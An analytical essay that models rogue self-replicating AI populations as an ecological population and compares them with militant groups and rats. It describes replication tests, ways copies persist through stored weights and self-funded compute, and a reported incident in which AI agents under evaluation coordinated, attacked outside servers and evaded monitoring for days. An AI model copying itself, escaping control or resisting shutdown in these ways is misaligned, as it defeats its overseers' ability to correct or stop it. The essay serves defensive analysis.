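# Copying and recruitment as limits on the growth of rogue AI populations

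## The argument that copies cannot be worn down

A rogue AI is an AI system that runs outside the control of its developer, its owner or any other responsible person. Researchers worry in particular about rogue systems that can copy themselves, because one such system could become a population of instances on many machines, with new copies replacing those that defenders shut down. Insurgents, terrorists and criminal gangs replace their losses by recruiting, and governments have kept some of these groups weak for years through arrests, killings and seizures of money, without eliminating them. Whether the same methods would work against AI copies is an open question.

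Suppose a militant group and a rogue AI population each have 1,000 members, and each loses 300 in one week. To recover, the militants must find 300 willing replacements, check that none of them is an informer, and teach them to handle explosives, forge papers or move money, all while in hiding. If they can add ten trained members a week, recovery will take thirty weeks, assuming no further arrests.

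The AI population has lost 300 instances of one model. Each of the remaining 700 has all the trained ability of the lost ones, so the replacements need no training. The population does need machines with enough memory and processing power to run 300 more copies, the money or stolen access to get those machines, and the ability to set up working copies on them. Two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, quoted in NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*, expect that even a slow replicator running on household gadgets would have a doubling time of days. Growing from 700 back to 1,000 takes about half a doubling, so a population that doubled once a week would be back at full strength in under four days.

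Degradation is a policy of steady removals meant to keep a group weak without expecting to end it. It is attractive against militants because of the thirty weeks, but some people doubt that it could work against AI because of the four days.

### Weights, running copies and stored copies

A trained AI model is stored as a file of learned numbers called weights. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. An expert in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* puts the file in a recent replication test at about 119 gigabytes, so a one-terabyte drive could hold eight copies. Running the model is more expensive than storing it because it takes compute, meaning processors, memory and electricity.

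Weights alone do not make a working agent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent placing its weights, its application code and its runtime environment on other machines without human supervision. The application code lets the model use tools and pursue a task, and the runtime environment is the software that loads the weights and generates answers from them. Some demonstrations do not meet this definition. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes an Anthropic test in which a very large model, GLM-5.2, spread across eight simulated devices but installed on each a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which could not have done the same.

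The Alignment Forum post *personality self replicators* considers agents that might spread without moving any weights, by copying the small files that hold their instructions and memory and calling on a model that somebody else hosts. These agents would multiply easily because the files are tiny, but the company hosting the model could cut them all off. That makes them a poor fit for an argument about populations that nobody can switch off, which mainly concerns copies that carry their own weights.

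A running copy is one instance of a model running on hardware. It is the natural unit for counting an AI population, because only running copies do anything. A stored copy is a file of weights that is not running. It costs almost nothing to keep, and someone can start it next week or in five years. Militant groups also have reserves, such as sleepers, sympathisers and fighters who have gone home for the winter. But these people eat, expect pay and need somewhere to hide, and sometimes one gives up or talks to the police. A stored copy has none of these needs and cannot defect while it is not running.

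*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) concludes that an agent that pays for its own computing from a digital wallet never dies. It only goes bankrupt, and anyone can reverse the bankruptcy with a small amount of money. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), even if weights have reached only a limited group of people, it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had copied them further. A defender who has shut down every running copy therefore cannot tell whether other copies of the weights remain.

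Stored copies make a population very hard to end, but they do much less to increase its size. A surviving running copy, a scheduled program or a person has to load a stored copy onto a machine before it can run, and after a wave of shutdowns the population is short of machines. One file is enough to start any number of running copies, so if a population has a thousand stored copies, the other 999 are insurance against deletion.

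### Why a headcount misleads

Police who arrest 300 militants know that they have removed 300 people. With AI the count can go wrong in both directions.

The software that runs language models routinely handles many requests in parallel from a single loaded set of weights, so one server might write fraudulent emails, manage bank accounts and probe a company's network within the same minute. Counting this as one running copy rather than three seems better, because a defender who shuts down the server ends all three jobs. Under this rule, however, the number of copies doesn't track the amount of work being done. If the surviving machines have spare capacity, they can take over the tasks of the lost copies before anyone starts a new one. A militant cell that loses a third of its people can make up less of the loss this way, because the remaining members can work only a little harder.

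In the opposite case, several machines hold only one copy between them. Anthropic ran one mid-sized model across fifteen Android TV boxes, at about $55 each, and together they produced 0.39 tokens per second, Tom's Hardware reports. A token is a word or a piece of one, so this is roughly 17 words a minute. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* gives Anthropic's estimate for a much bigger fleet, modelled on a real network of hijacked devices called Kimwolf. It could hold about 133,000 copies of a model, but their combined computing power would be at most roughly that of 40 H100s, the Nvidia processors common in AI data centres. That is more than 3,000 copies per H100 of computing power, and 40 H100s would fit in about five ordinary data-centre servers. Any estimate of the size of an AI population should therefore include how much compute the copies have between them.

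### Whether such a population exists

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported a self-sustaining rogue AI population, meaning one that replaces its own losses on machines outside its developer's control. The Anthropic researchers wrote in October, as quoted by NDTV, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Also in October, Sourbut (2026) sorted the known incidents in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* and found that AI systems had already broken into other people's computers and broken out of their own test environments, but that full escape remained hypothetical.

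The closest case so far came in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents under evaluation found a way to communicate with one another. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and ran code on its servers. When Hugging Face locked them out, they turned on OpenAI's own infrastructure and carried on for six days, until OpenAI's monitoring flagged the activity and the company began shutting the runs down. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* declines to call them sovereign because they earned nothing, held no funds and bought no compute. That test is too strict, since a population running entirely on stolen machines could also sustain itself. It matters more that OpenAI still had runs it could stop.

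Attacks that criminals automate are dangerous, but they are not cases of rogue AI. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* describes a system that finds software flaws, writes the attack and launches it without supervision. A human operator had set up that system for human purposes.

Experts disagree about how soon this might change. Anthropic roughly projects that small models could have the necessary abilities by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the same research. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario was reasonable to consider but cautioned against reading it as a prediction.

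### The argument in five premises

The short version of the argument is that a rogue AI can't be shut down once it can reliably copy itself to many computers. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the safety group Palisade Research, warned of a point at which "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI" because it could copy itself to thousands of computers (quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*). *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade's paper on its replication tests, makes the same point about the lack of a "single off switch". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) holds that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI can replicate reliably, and that copies which evade detection better would crowd out the rest.

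These are mostly claims about *ending* a population. They leave room for the possibility that defenders could keep it small indefinitely, which is what governments settle for with many militant groups. To rule that out as well takes a longer argument, and the comparison with militants supplies it:

1. A slow flow of skilled people limits a militant group.
2. That slow flow is the reason steady removals can hold the group down.
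3. An AI population gains a fully skilled member whenever it can start a copy.
4. Hardware, money and replication skill do not limit an AI population tightly enough to help the defender.
5. So steady removals cannot hold an AI population down.

Replication skill, in premise 4, is the ability to obtain a machine, set up a working copy on it and keep it running.

The evidence for premise 1 consists of historical estimates of membership over time, captured personnel records, and accounts of how long training takes. It is patchy because such groups hide their numbers. Some groups may also have had plenty of recruits but run short of weapons, cash or safe houses, in which case skilled people were not the limiting factor.

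Premise 2 is harder to establish because it is a claim about why removals work. Arrests and killings reduce a group's membership, but they also frighten sympathisers, make the remaining members suspicious of one another, break lines of communication and cost the group money. Testing the premise requires comparing groups that lost skilled people with similar groups that did not, and separating the effect of lost skill from the effects of everything else that happened to them. If fear and mistrust are the main reasons removals weaken militant groups, the ease of copying takes away only part of what makes degradation effective, and the next question is whether anything like mistrust could arise among copies.

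Premise 3 initially looks like the safest of the five, because the same weights give the same abilities. In Palisade's experiments, the rate at which Anthropic's best models completed the whole replication sequence rose from 6% to 81% within a year, though the researchers had told the models to replicate and directed them to deliberately vulnerable machines. The phrase "fully skilled" may still be too strong. A new copy has the model's general abilities, but it has its predecessor's passwords, contacts and working notes only if something passed them on. A population that can get only small machines may also have to run a weaker model, as in the GLM-5.2 test.

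Most of the objections are to premise 4. The relevant evidence comes from the price and supply of hardware, the history of computer worms and botnets, and direct tests of replication skill. In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues built a set of such tests called RepliBench, which divided the skill into obtaining resources, getting the weights out, replicating onto new compute and persisting there for long periods. The five models they tested succeeded at many of the component tasks but posed no credible threat of completing the whole process. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still listed cloud providers' identity checks among the steps that models could not reliably get past.

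Sceptics add that the tests are too easy and the models too big. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected far less from the same models on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Jeff Watkins, an AI executive, told Live Science that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos needs too many resources for self-replication to be feasible at present. *The Closing Window* argues instead that frontier models are small enough that a catastrophically dangerous one could very likely run on a cluster of machines that nobody monitors. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Watkins is describing a model that has to move hundreds of gigabytes through other people's networks, whereas a cluster can sit in a rented room with the weights already on it. The strength of the limit on copying therefore depends on how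 a copy gets its machine.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an agent that earns enough to rent new machines and treats each one as disposable. For a population of such agents, losing a machine is a business expense. Defenders would then do better trying to make machines cost more than the copies earn than trying to shut down as many as possible.

Premise 5, the conclusion, does not follow from the other four premises alone. The argument is helped by the fact that removals depend on detection, which may come too late. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may fail if AI systems gain control of significant resources before anyone notices the danger. But even copies that are easy to replace can be removed faster than they are replaced. A population that doubles every week still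 grows if defenders remove 300 of every 1,000 members each week, but if they can find and remove 600, it shrinks by a fifth each week, however skilled each new copy is.

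## Growth rate, ceiling and removals

The phrase "limit on growth" can refer to how fast a population grows or to how large it can get, which are separate matters. If a single copy doubled every week, there would be more than a billion copies after thirty weeks, but the population would run out of machines long before then.

The growth rate, r, is how fast a population would grow, per member and unit of time, if nothing limited its growth or removed its members. The ceiling, K, is the largest population that the available people, hardware or money can support. A militant group with few trainers in a province full of sympathisers has a low growth rate and a high ceiling. The reverse is true of an AI that can copy itself in an hour but has only forty machines to run on.

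Premise 1, that a slow flow of skilled people limits militant groups, is about the growth rate, r. Premise 4 mixes r with the ceiling, K, because replication skill mostly affects how quickly new copies appear, while hardware and money mostly affect how many there can be. Evidence that copying is very fast would therefore do little to show that the population would be large.

### The logistic equation with removals

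Ecologists usually combine r and K in the logistic equation, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst introduced in the nineteenth century. Verhulst accepted Malthus's point that a population tends to double at regular intervals, but added that food gets harder to find as it does. With a term for removals, the equation is:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − hN

N is the current number of members, and dN/dt is its rate of change. The term rN is unlimited growth, in which each member adds r new members per unit of time. The bracket, 1 − N/K, is the fraction of the population ceiling K that is still unfilled. It is close to 1 when the population is tiny, so growth is nearly exponential, and it falls to 0 when the population reaches K. The last term, hN, removes a fraction h of the members per unit of time through arrest, death, shutdown or deletion. This assumes that each member faces the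 same risk whatever the population's size, which would be wrong if copies became harder to detect as their number fell.

The population stops changing when additions equal removals. Setting dN/dt to zero and dividing by N gives r(1 − N/K) = h, and solving for N gives the steady level:

N∗ = K(1 − h/r)

*Stability analysis and optimal control of the logistic equation* (Lemos-Silva, Vaz and Torres, 2024) proves that whenever h is smaller than r, the population ends up at N∗ from any starting size above zero. The population grows when it is below N∗, because there is enough free room for additions to exceed removals, and shrinks when it is above. If h is at least as large as r, removals match or exceed additions even when the whole ceiling is free, so no positive steady level exists and the population dies out. In an example from Math Insight's *Harvest of natural populations*, a population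 with a growth rate of 0.2 per step settles at 75% of its ceiling when 5% of it is removed at each step.

The population that doubles every week has a growth rate r of about 0.69, and losing 300 of every 1,000 copies a week corresponds to a removal rate h of about 0.36. At those rates, the population would grow indefinitely without a ceiling, but with one it settles at 49% of the ceiling. So even if defenders cannot remove copies fast enough to shrink a small population, they may still be keeping it to about half the size it would otherwise reach.

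Subtracting h from r and leaving the rest of the logistic equation alone can give the wrong result when h is greater than r, because the growth rate becomes negative. *Eco-evolutionary "fitness" in 3 dimensions* (2014) describes this problem with a negative r. If the population is above its ceiling, the rate and the bracket are both negative, so their product is positive and the equation makes an overcrowded, dying population grow.

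### A slow population and a fast one

The numbers below are illustrative and aren't estimates for any real group or AI system. Both populations have a ceiling of 1,000 members, and the defender wants to hold each at 300.

| | Militant group | AI population |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate (r) | 0.5 a year | 1 a week |
| Doubling time with no limits | 17 months | 5 days |
| Removal rate (h) for a steady level of 30% | 0.35 a year | 0.7 a week |
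| Chance that a given member is lost | 30% in a year | 50% in a week |
| Removals at the steady level | 105 a year | 210 a week |
| Removal rate for eradication | 0.5 a year | 1 a week |
| Regrowth from 1% to 50% of the ceiling | 9.2 years | 4.6 weeks |

A removal rate of 0.7 a week eliminates about 50% of copies in a week, not 70%, because the rate applies continuously to the copies that remain. Each copy survives the week with probability e^(−0.7), or about 0.497.

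The ratio h/r is 0.7 in both columns, so both populations settle at 30% of their ceilings. But holding the AI population at 300 takes about 10,900 removals a year, roughly a hundred times as many as for the militants. If the defender removed copies at the rate police remove militants in this example, 0.35 a year, the AI population would settle at 99.3% of its ceiling.

How hard it is to remove half the copies each week depends on the defender's tools. A hosting company can close thousands of accounts in an afternoon, faster than any police force can make arrests, but the hard part is knowing which accounts to close.

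The regrowth times assume that removals have stopped. The ratio of used to free room, N/(K − N), then grows exponentially at rate r. This ratio is 1/99 when the population is at 1% of its ceiling and 1 at 50%, so growing from 1% to 50% takes ln(99)/r, or about 4.6/r.

A population recovers more slowly if the defender keeps up the removals after a successful crackdown. The equation can be rewritten as (r − h)N(1 − N/N∗), so a population under steady removals behaves like an undisturbed one with growth rate r − h and ceiling N∗. Growing from 1% to half of that lower ceiling now takes the militants 31 years and the AI population 15 weeks. Both times are more than triple what they were before, but 15 weeks is still short enough that a defender who lost interest for one season would have to start again.

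Rat control offers real examples of this. Anstead (2020), in *History, Rats, Fleas, and Opossums. II*, recounts a test in Grady County, Georgia, where health workers cleared farms of rats in 1953 and 1954. Three months after the work ended, rats were back on about 5% of the farms. At the next three annual inspections they were on 29%, 33% and 42%, even though some farmers had kept up their own control. Rodents returned much faster in Upper Guinea, where villagers reported that the effects of a 30-day poisoning campaign lasted two to three months. *Rodent control to fight Lassa fever* notes that this is about how long the local species would need to return to its ceiling after losing 90% of its numbers. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.4/r, so r for these rodents would be roughly 1.5 to 2.2 a month, which is higher than for the militants in the table and lower than for the AI copies.

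### Removing a fixed number

A police force with a fixed budget may remove about the same number of people each year whether the group is large or small. Gutfraind (2018), in *Understanding Terrorist Organizations with a Dynamic Model*, assumes this for counter-terrorism. In the logistic equation it means replacing hN with a constant quota, Q:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − Q

The growth term is zero when the population is zero or at its ceiling, K. It is largest halfway between, at N = K/2, where it equals r × K/2 × 1/2, or rK/4. If the defender removes more than this per unit of time, the population collapses from any starting size. With a ceiling of 1,000, the threshold is 125 militants a year or 250 copies a week.

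When the quota is below the threshold, additions exactly balance it at two population sizes, which Lemos-Silva and colleagues give as ½(K ± √(K² − 4QK/r)). For a quota of 100 militants a year or 200 copies a week, each 80% of its threshold, the two sizes are 724 and 276. The population returns to 724 after small disturbances, but 276 is a tipping point below which it shrinks to zero. If the militants have withstood 100 arrests a year for a decade and a split in the leadership then cuts them to 250, they add only about 94 members a year, so the same 100 arrests a year eventually eliminate the group.

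Removing a fixed number of people each year, combined with a single large removal, can therefore turn a stalemate into a collapse. This doesn't happen when removals are proportional to the population. But the defender must keep finding 100 people a year as the group shrinks from 250 to 150 to 50, which is hard when militants are hiding. Finding AI copies may be easier if they all leave the same traces, or much harder if the last ones are on machines that nobody monitors.

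A count of shutdowns is a poor measure of success because sustained removals peak at rK/4 and then fall as h rises further. Fishery managers call this peak the maximum sustainable yield, and *A Logistic-Harvest Model with Allee Effect under Multiplicative Noise* (2020) derives it for proportional removals, where it occurs at h = r/2. For the AI population in the table, an h of 0.3 a week leaves 700 copies and removes 210 of them a week. An h of 0.7 also removes 210 a week but leaves only 300 copies, so an agency that reported 210 shutdowns every week could be facing either population. If the agency then raised h to 0.9, only 100 copies would remain, but its reported shutdowns would fall to 90 a week, which would probably be mistaken for worse performance.

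### Copying raises the growth rate and leaves the ceiling alone

The steady level is K(1 − h/r), so as the growth rate r rises, the steady level approaches the ceiling K but never passes it. If defenders kept h at 0.7 a week and the AI population's growth rate rose tenfold, from 1 to 10 a week, its steady level would rise from 30% to 93% of the ceiling. Another tenfold increase would raise it only to 99.3%.

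The ceiling multiplies the whole expression, so halving K halves the steady level whatever r is. Halving the ceiling would cut the population with an r of 10 a week from 930 copies to 465. To do the same with removals alone, defenders would have to raise h from 0.7 to 5.35 a week, nearly eight times as much. Removals work far better against the militants, because h is already close to r. Raising h from 0.35 to 0.425 a year would halve the group.

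Rats are again a useful comparison because people have tried both methods on them. According to *Rattus population genomics across the Haida Gwaii archipelago*, long-term poisoning to thin out invasive rats is ineffective because rats breed faster when few are left and come to resist or avoid the bait. The logistic equation already includes the faster breeding, through the bracketed term for free room. On its own, faster breeding only means that the poisoning can never stop. Resistance is worse for the defender because it lowers h for the same amount of work.

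Cutting the food supply instead lowers K, the population ceiling. *Waste reduction decreases rat activity from peri-urban environment* reports an experiment in which invasive rats became less active when there was less human refuse, while the activity of native rodents, which didn't depend on it, changed little. Anstead also writes that slum clearance and better housing left rats fewer places to live in the American South after 1945. US cases of flea-borne typhus, which rats carried, fell from 5,401 in 1944 to 98 in 1956. But new insecticides and rat poisons came into use in the same years, so we can't attribute that decline to a lower ceiling alone.

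Whether copying leaves K unchanged depends partly on how one writes the equation. Verhulst originally wrote population growth as rN − αN², where α measures how much members interfere with one another. In this form the population levels off at r/α, so doubling r doubles the final population. Roger Arditi and colleagues argued in 2016 that ecologists should return to this form and stop using the term "carrying capacity", because the usual form gave paradoxical results when they linked several habitats by migration. In *Using a (slightly) more realistic model resolves the perfect mixing paradox* (2017), Ramos-Jiliberto and Moisset de Espanés replied that the paradox came from how Arditi's group had modelled migration, and that it disappears if animals move from fuller habitats to emptier ones.

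For AI copies, the right form depends on what limits the population. Verhulst was thinking of farmland or dwellings, which are either occupied or not. Machines are similar, and 1,000 of them with room for one copy each will hold 1,000 copies whether copying takes an hour or a month. But crowding could also work through attention, if more copies caused more complaints and investigations and so raised the risk to each copy. In that case α is fixed, the steady level is (r − h)/α, and faster copying leads to a larger population. The main lesson is therefore most reliable where hardware is the limit.

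Replication skill affects both the growth rate and the ceiling, K, because an AI that gets better at breaking into machines can copy itself faster and can also reach machines that were closed to it before. If defenders delete a copy but don't fix the flaw that let it in, another copy can move onto the machine. Fixing the flaw as well lowers K by one.

### Training delays and growth in jumps

The logistic equation assumes that a new member starts adding others at once, which is roughly right for an AI copy but clearly wrong for a bomb-maker. In 1948 the ecologist G. E. Hutchinson proposed a version in which growth depends on how crowded the population was some time earlier. In this version, the population overshoots its ceiling and then swings up and down indefinitely if r times the delay exceeds π/2, as *Global dynamics of a novel delayed logistic equation arising from cell biology* (2019)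 notes. This would take a delay of more than three years for the militants and more than eleven days for the AI population.

In Hutchinson's version, the population survives however long the delay is, and its final size doesn't depend on the delay. Lin, Hsu and Wolkowicz (2021) discuss this odd feature in *Population Growth and Competition Models with Decay and Competition Consistent Delay*, and propose instead that growth today should be proportional to the number of members who were alive one delay ago and have survived since. In a militant group, a trainer arrested halfway through a course would then produce no recruits. With this change, the swings disappear, and the population dies out if the delay is too long. The limit is (1/h) × ln(r/h), which is just over one year for the militants in the table. With a six-month course, the group would settle at about 12% of its ceiling instead of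 30%.

This strengthens premise 2 of the argument because it explains why slow training makes steady arrests more effective. But a copy also takes time to set up. Applied to the AI population, the same formula gives a limit of three and a half days, and a delay of one day lowers the steady level from 30% to about 18%. Slowing the setup of each new copy, for example with checks on new cloud accounts, would therefore reduce the population as well as delay its growth. The effect would be smaller if copies were harder to notice during setup than when running.

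The equation also assumes smooth growth, whereas an AI population might go for weeks without finding a new machine and then take over a cluster with room for hundreds of copies. Be'er and Assaf (2016) find in *Rare events in stochastic populations under bursty reproduction* that growth in bursts makes an established population go extinct exponentially sooner, because births are rarer and a long run of deaths between them is more likely. Bursts also make survival exponentially more likely for a population that is on its way to extinction. This second result is a problem for a defender who has pushed h just above r and is waiting for the population to die out, since the capture of one large cluster could undo months of removals.

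A further assumption is that each member adds the most when the population is small and has plenty of room to grow. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, consider the case in which AI agents are better at breaking into computers as a team. In their equation, a population of N agents changes by N(κp − μ) over one attempt, where p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, κ is the number of agents added per member after a success, and μ is the share of agents lost in the meantime. If the agents work alone, p is the same for any N, and the population grows if p exceeds μ/κ. If they work together, p rises with N, and the population shrinks below a critical size and grows above it, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect.

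In Crawley and Tanaka's worked example, a team of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time and needs to succeed 20% of the time to sustain itself. The critical size is about 463 agents. That figure is very sensitive to how much agents gain from working together, which nobody has measured for this task. Doubling the parameter for this gain lowers the critical size to about 86. Crawley and Tanaka present the model as a toy, and it has no ceiling, so a population past the critical size keeps growing. If there is an Allee effect, though, defenders can get the population under the critical size and keep the remaining copies from being reinforced, without having to remove every copy.

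### A ceiling that moves

Ecologists often let K vary with the seasons, as *Population Models With Delay in Dynamic Environment* does for animals whose food peaks in the autumn. For AI copies, K seems more likely to rise steadily as hardware gets cheaper and smaller models become more capable. If K grows at a constant rate g, the population settles at a share 1 − (h + g)/r of K. If K doubled every year, the AI population in the table would stay at about 29% of it, and so would also double every year. The militants could not keep up with that growth even if nobody arrested them, because their r of 0.5 a year is less than the 0.69 needed to double every year.

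To keep the AI population at 300 copies, a defender would have to raise the removal rate h from 0.7 to 0.85 a week when the ceiling reached 2,000, and to 0.925 when it reached 4,000. Eradication takes an h of 1, so after a few more doublings of the ceiling, holding the population at 300 would require almost as high a removal rate as eradicating it.

The logistic equation is less reliable when the ceiling falls. It uses the growth rate, r, to set how fast a population above the ceiling shrinks, so a fast-growing population adjusts quickly and a slow-growing one takes years. This may fit militants, who can last for years after their money runs out, but AI copies stop as soon as their machines are switched off, whatever their r was.

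### Chance extinction

The logistic equation treats N as continuous, and in it a population with h below r never reaches zero. Real populations have a whole number of members, and a small one can die out by chance. *Phase diagram for a logistic system under bounded stochasticity* (2018) states that when members are lost faster than they can be added, the time to extinction rises only with the logarithm of the starting size. When they can be added faster than they are lost, it rises exponentially with the size at which the population settles.

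If defenders got h up to 1.2 a week against the AI population, 1,000 copies would last about 35 weeks, and 10,000 would last only 12 weeks longer. If they hold h at 0.7, everything depends on the ceiling. Ovaskainen and Meerson (2010), in *Stochastic models of population extinction*, give a formula for a standard model that matches the equation used here. With R standing for r/h, the mean time to extinction is approximately:

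R/(h(R − 1)²) × √(2π/K) × exp(K(ln R − 1 + 1/R))

With the numbers in the table, K is multiplied by 0.057 in the exponent, so the expected survival time roughly doubles with every twelve places added to the ceiling. At a ceiling of 1,000, extinction by chance is practically impossible. At a ceiling of 100, with about 30 running copies, the AI population would last around 15 years on average, and at a ceiling of 50, around 15 months. Militants with the same ratio of removals to growth would last about 1,600 and 130 years at those ceilings, because they gain and lose members much more slowly. At the same ratio, faster copying shortens the expected survival time, because a population that turns over every week has many more chances a year to die out.

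These times assume that members are lost independently. Bad conditions that hit all members at once are much more dangerous. Ovaskainen and Meerson report that under strong shared shocks the time to extinction rises only as a power of K, and that if the bad spells are long enough it doesn't depend on K at all. AI copies may be especially exposed because, as Lo and Zhao (2026) point out in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, copies with the same weights and infrastructure can fail together. All of these models also assume that a population that reaches zero stays there, but an AI population with no running copies is permanently gone only if no stored copy remains.

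## How militant and criminal groups gain and lose members

The growth rate of 0.5 a year for the militants above was an assumption. A real group's rate depends on how long it takes to turn a stranger into a working member and how many people drop out along the way. Premise 1 holds that this flow of skilled people is slow enough to limit the group's growth. Much of the evidence comes from paperwork that groups such as al-Qaeda and the Islamic State kept on their own members. Researchers have also made one serious attempt to estimate the membership of Mexico's drug cartels from deaths and arrests.

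### From stranger to specialist

A group first has to find people who are willing to join. *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2012) argues that such people are rare, even in populations that believe deeply in the cause, and that recruiting them creates security risks. A group that can operate openly avoids most of this difficulty. During the Afghan war against the Soviet Union, Osama bin Laden financed the Bureau of Services, which recruited in Muslim communities from South-East Asia to the United States. It paid for travel and ran guest houses in Pakistan, according to the 9/11 Commission (2004), the US inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001.

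In *The Math Behind Cartel Recruitment in Mexico*, the mathematician Rafael Prieto-Curiel tells Zissis that Mexican cartels rely more on their members' friends, relatives and neighbours. This is presumably safer than approaching strangers, but it works best where the cartel already has people. Prieto-Curiel contrasts Acapulco, where members keep bringing in others, with Mérida, where the cartels have almost no presence and so nobody to do the recruiting.

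The Islamic State left unusually good records of how it vetted recruits. Dodwell, Milton and Rassler (2016), in *The Caliphate's Global Workforce*, analysed entry records for 4,173 people, nearly all foreigners, most of whom crossed into Syria in 2013 and 2014. The standard form had spaces for the person who recommended the recruit, the facilitator who arranged the crossing, any earlier fighting experience, and a contact address. One facilitator, Abu-Muhammad al-Shimali, handled 31% of the entries, and the top five together handled 47%. At least 93% of the crossings took place at six border points.

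Relying on personal recommendations and a few trusted facilitators helps keep informers out, but recruits can enter only as fast as those few people can handle them. The length of the checks is unknown because the entry form had a space for the date of entry but not for the date of acceptance. The share of applicants who failed is also unclear, since anyone the group rejected before the border would have left no form.

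Most recruits needed training. Only 9.6% reported having fought in a jihad before, though the true share is probably higher because some thought the question excluded the war in Syria. 78 had worked in the armed forces or the police. The group also took in about 400 people under 18, some of whom it seems to have been preparing for later roles. Officials sent two boys from Tashkent, aged 14 and 12, to a camp and noted that they should return to their father afterwards.

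A group with a safe place to train can give basic training to large numbers of people. The Independent's *Al-Qa'ida trained over 100,000 terrorists at Afghanistan bases, says US intelligence* reports that US intelligence officials estimated that 70,000 to 120,000 people had trained in al-Qaeda's Afghan camps before the American-led invasion. That was at least three times as high as earlier estimates, so the numbers are very uncertain, and training at a camp did not make someone a member of al-Qaeda. American RadioWorks' *New Details of the al Qaeda Plot* recounts that all nineteen September 11 hijackers had been through the camps, but that their plot still took years to prepare.

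A recruit may also wait a long time for work. In 2008 the Islamic State's predecessor in Iraq reviewed its recent setbacks and described a foreign fighter who knew computing and several languages and had contacts among skilled currency counterfeiters. His commander never used any of this. After months of idleness and a single raid, in which he was wounded, the fighter decided to go home. By 2013 the group was trying to make better use of its recruits' skills. Dodwell and colleagues found notes on the entry forms that identified former radar controllers and people who had assisted in surgery. A media official in Aleppo had asked for one recruit by name because the recruit knew advertising design.

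Specialist skills take the longest to teach, and groups sometimes get them by finding someone who already has them. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight — and Hindsight* calls finding a suicide operative who could fly large jets a "critical constraint" on al-Qaeda. The first two men assigned to the operation failed to learn to fly. Al-Qaeda got its fourth pilot when Hani Hanjour turned up at one of its camps. He had studied in the United States on and off since 1991 and earned a commercial pilot's certificate in 1999, so al-Qaeda did not have to spend years training him from nothing. The supply of skilled members therefore depends partly on who happens to volunteer, which premise 1 leaves out if "slow" refers only to training.

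### Informers, deserters and thieves

Groups lose people and money throughout this process, and some of their precautions make the losses worse. Shapiro and Siegel read ninety memoirs by people who had belonged to terrorist groups between 1880 and the present. Fifty-seven described significant trouble with members who did not do what their leaders wanted, and twenty-five mentioned keeping records that could help the police find people. The memoirs come from survivors who chose to write, few of whom were Islamists, so the proportions may not hold for every group.

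Shapiro and Siegel think that a shortage of recruits explains why a secret organisation would keep such records, even though doing so looks foolish. A leader with few volunteers can't simply dismiss everyone who steals or disobeys, so the leader has to go on using some unreliable people and needs to remember who did what in order to discipline them. Leaders also die or go to prison, and what they know is lost unless somebody has written it down.

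Captured documents can help police a great deal. In November 1986 French police found a large cache of documents belonging to ETA, the Basque separatist group, in a chair factory. French and Spanish police used them in a series of damaging raids. The following year the French caught one of ETA's top leaders carrying a chart of the organisation.

A defector can harm a group far more than the loss of one member would, because they can expose others. The Islamic State's recruitment forms became public after a man who described himself as a disillusioned fighter stole about 11,000 files and left. Many were duplicates, but they named thousands of recruits, and most included contact details for family or friends.

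His files also recorded 431 departures from Islamic State territory. Most people left for medical treatment or family reasons, and many of those with family reasons were going to fetch relatives. A few had given up on military life. Officials wrote beside two other names that the person had lied and would go to prison if they came back. We can't calculate a desertion rate from these records, because many of those who left planned to return, and people who deserted secretly are unlikely to have filled in a form.

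Fear of informers can damage a group as much as informers do. One memoir of life in an Algerian Islamist group describes how members killed a fund-raiser called Djamel, saying they had heard he was informing. Others in the group believed the killers had been stealing from him and wanted to cover it up.

Theft is common in militant groups. Shapiro and Siegel's *Underfunding in Terrorist Organizations* tries to explain why operatives are often short of cash in groups that seem to have plenty. For safety, leaders pass money through middlemen they can't watch closely, and some of the middlemen keep part of it. In the late 1990s, al-Qaeda's military commander accused the group's explosives expert of taking 75,000 rupees for his family's trip to Egypt, spending 40,000 on tickets and keeping the rest.

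Shapiro argues that the people who last longest in terrorist networks tend to be less committed and less willing to volunteer for dangerous missions. If so, steady losses could make a group's membership increasingly cautious or self-interested, even while the group stays the same size.

### Estimating the membership of Mexico's cartels

These documents cover parts of the process but don't allow a running total of gains and losses. Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico*, tried to produce one for 150 Mexican cartels. No census of cartel members exists, so they worked backwards from national figures for homicides, missing persons and imprisonment, together with a map of which cartels were allies or rivals in 2020. In their model, the membership Cᵢ of cartel i changes each week according to:

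dCᵢ/dt = ρCᵢ − ηCᵢ/C − θ Σ CᵢCⱼSᵢⱼ − ωCᵢ²

The four terms are:

- Recruitment, ρCᵢ. Each cartel gains members in proportion to its size. The fitted rate is 2.52 recruits per 1,000 members a week, or about 13% a year.
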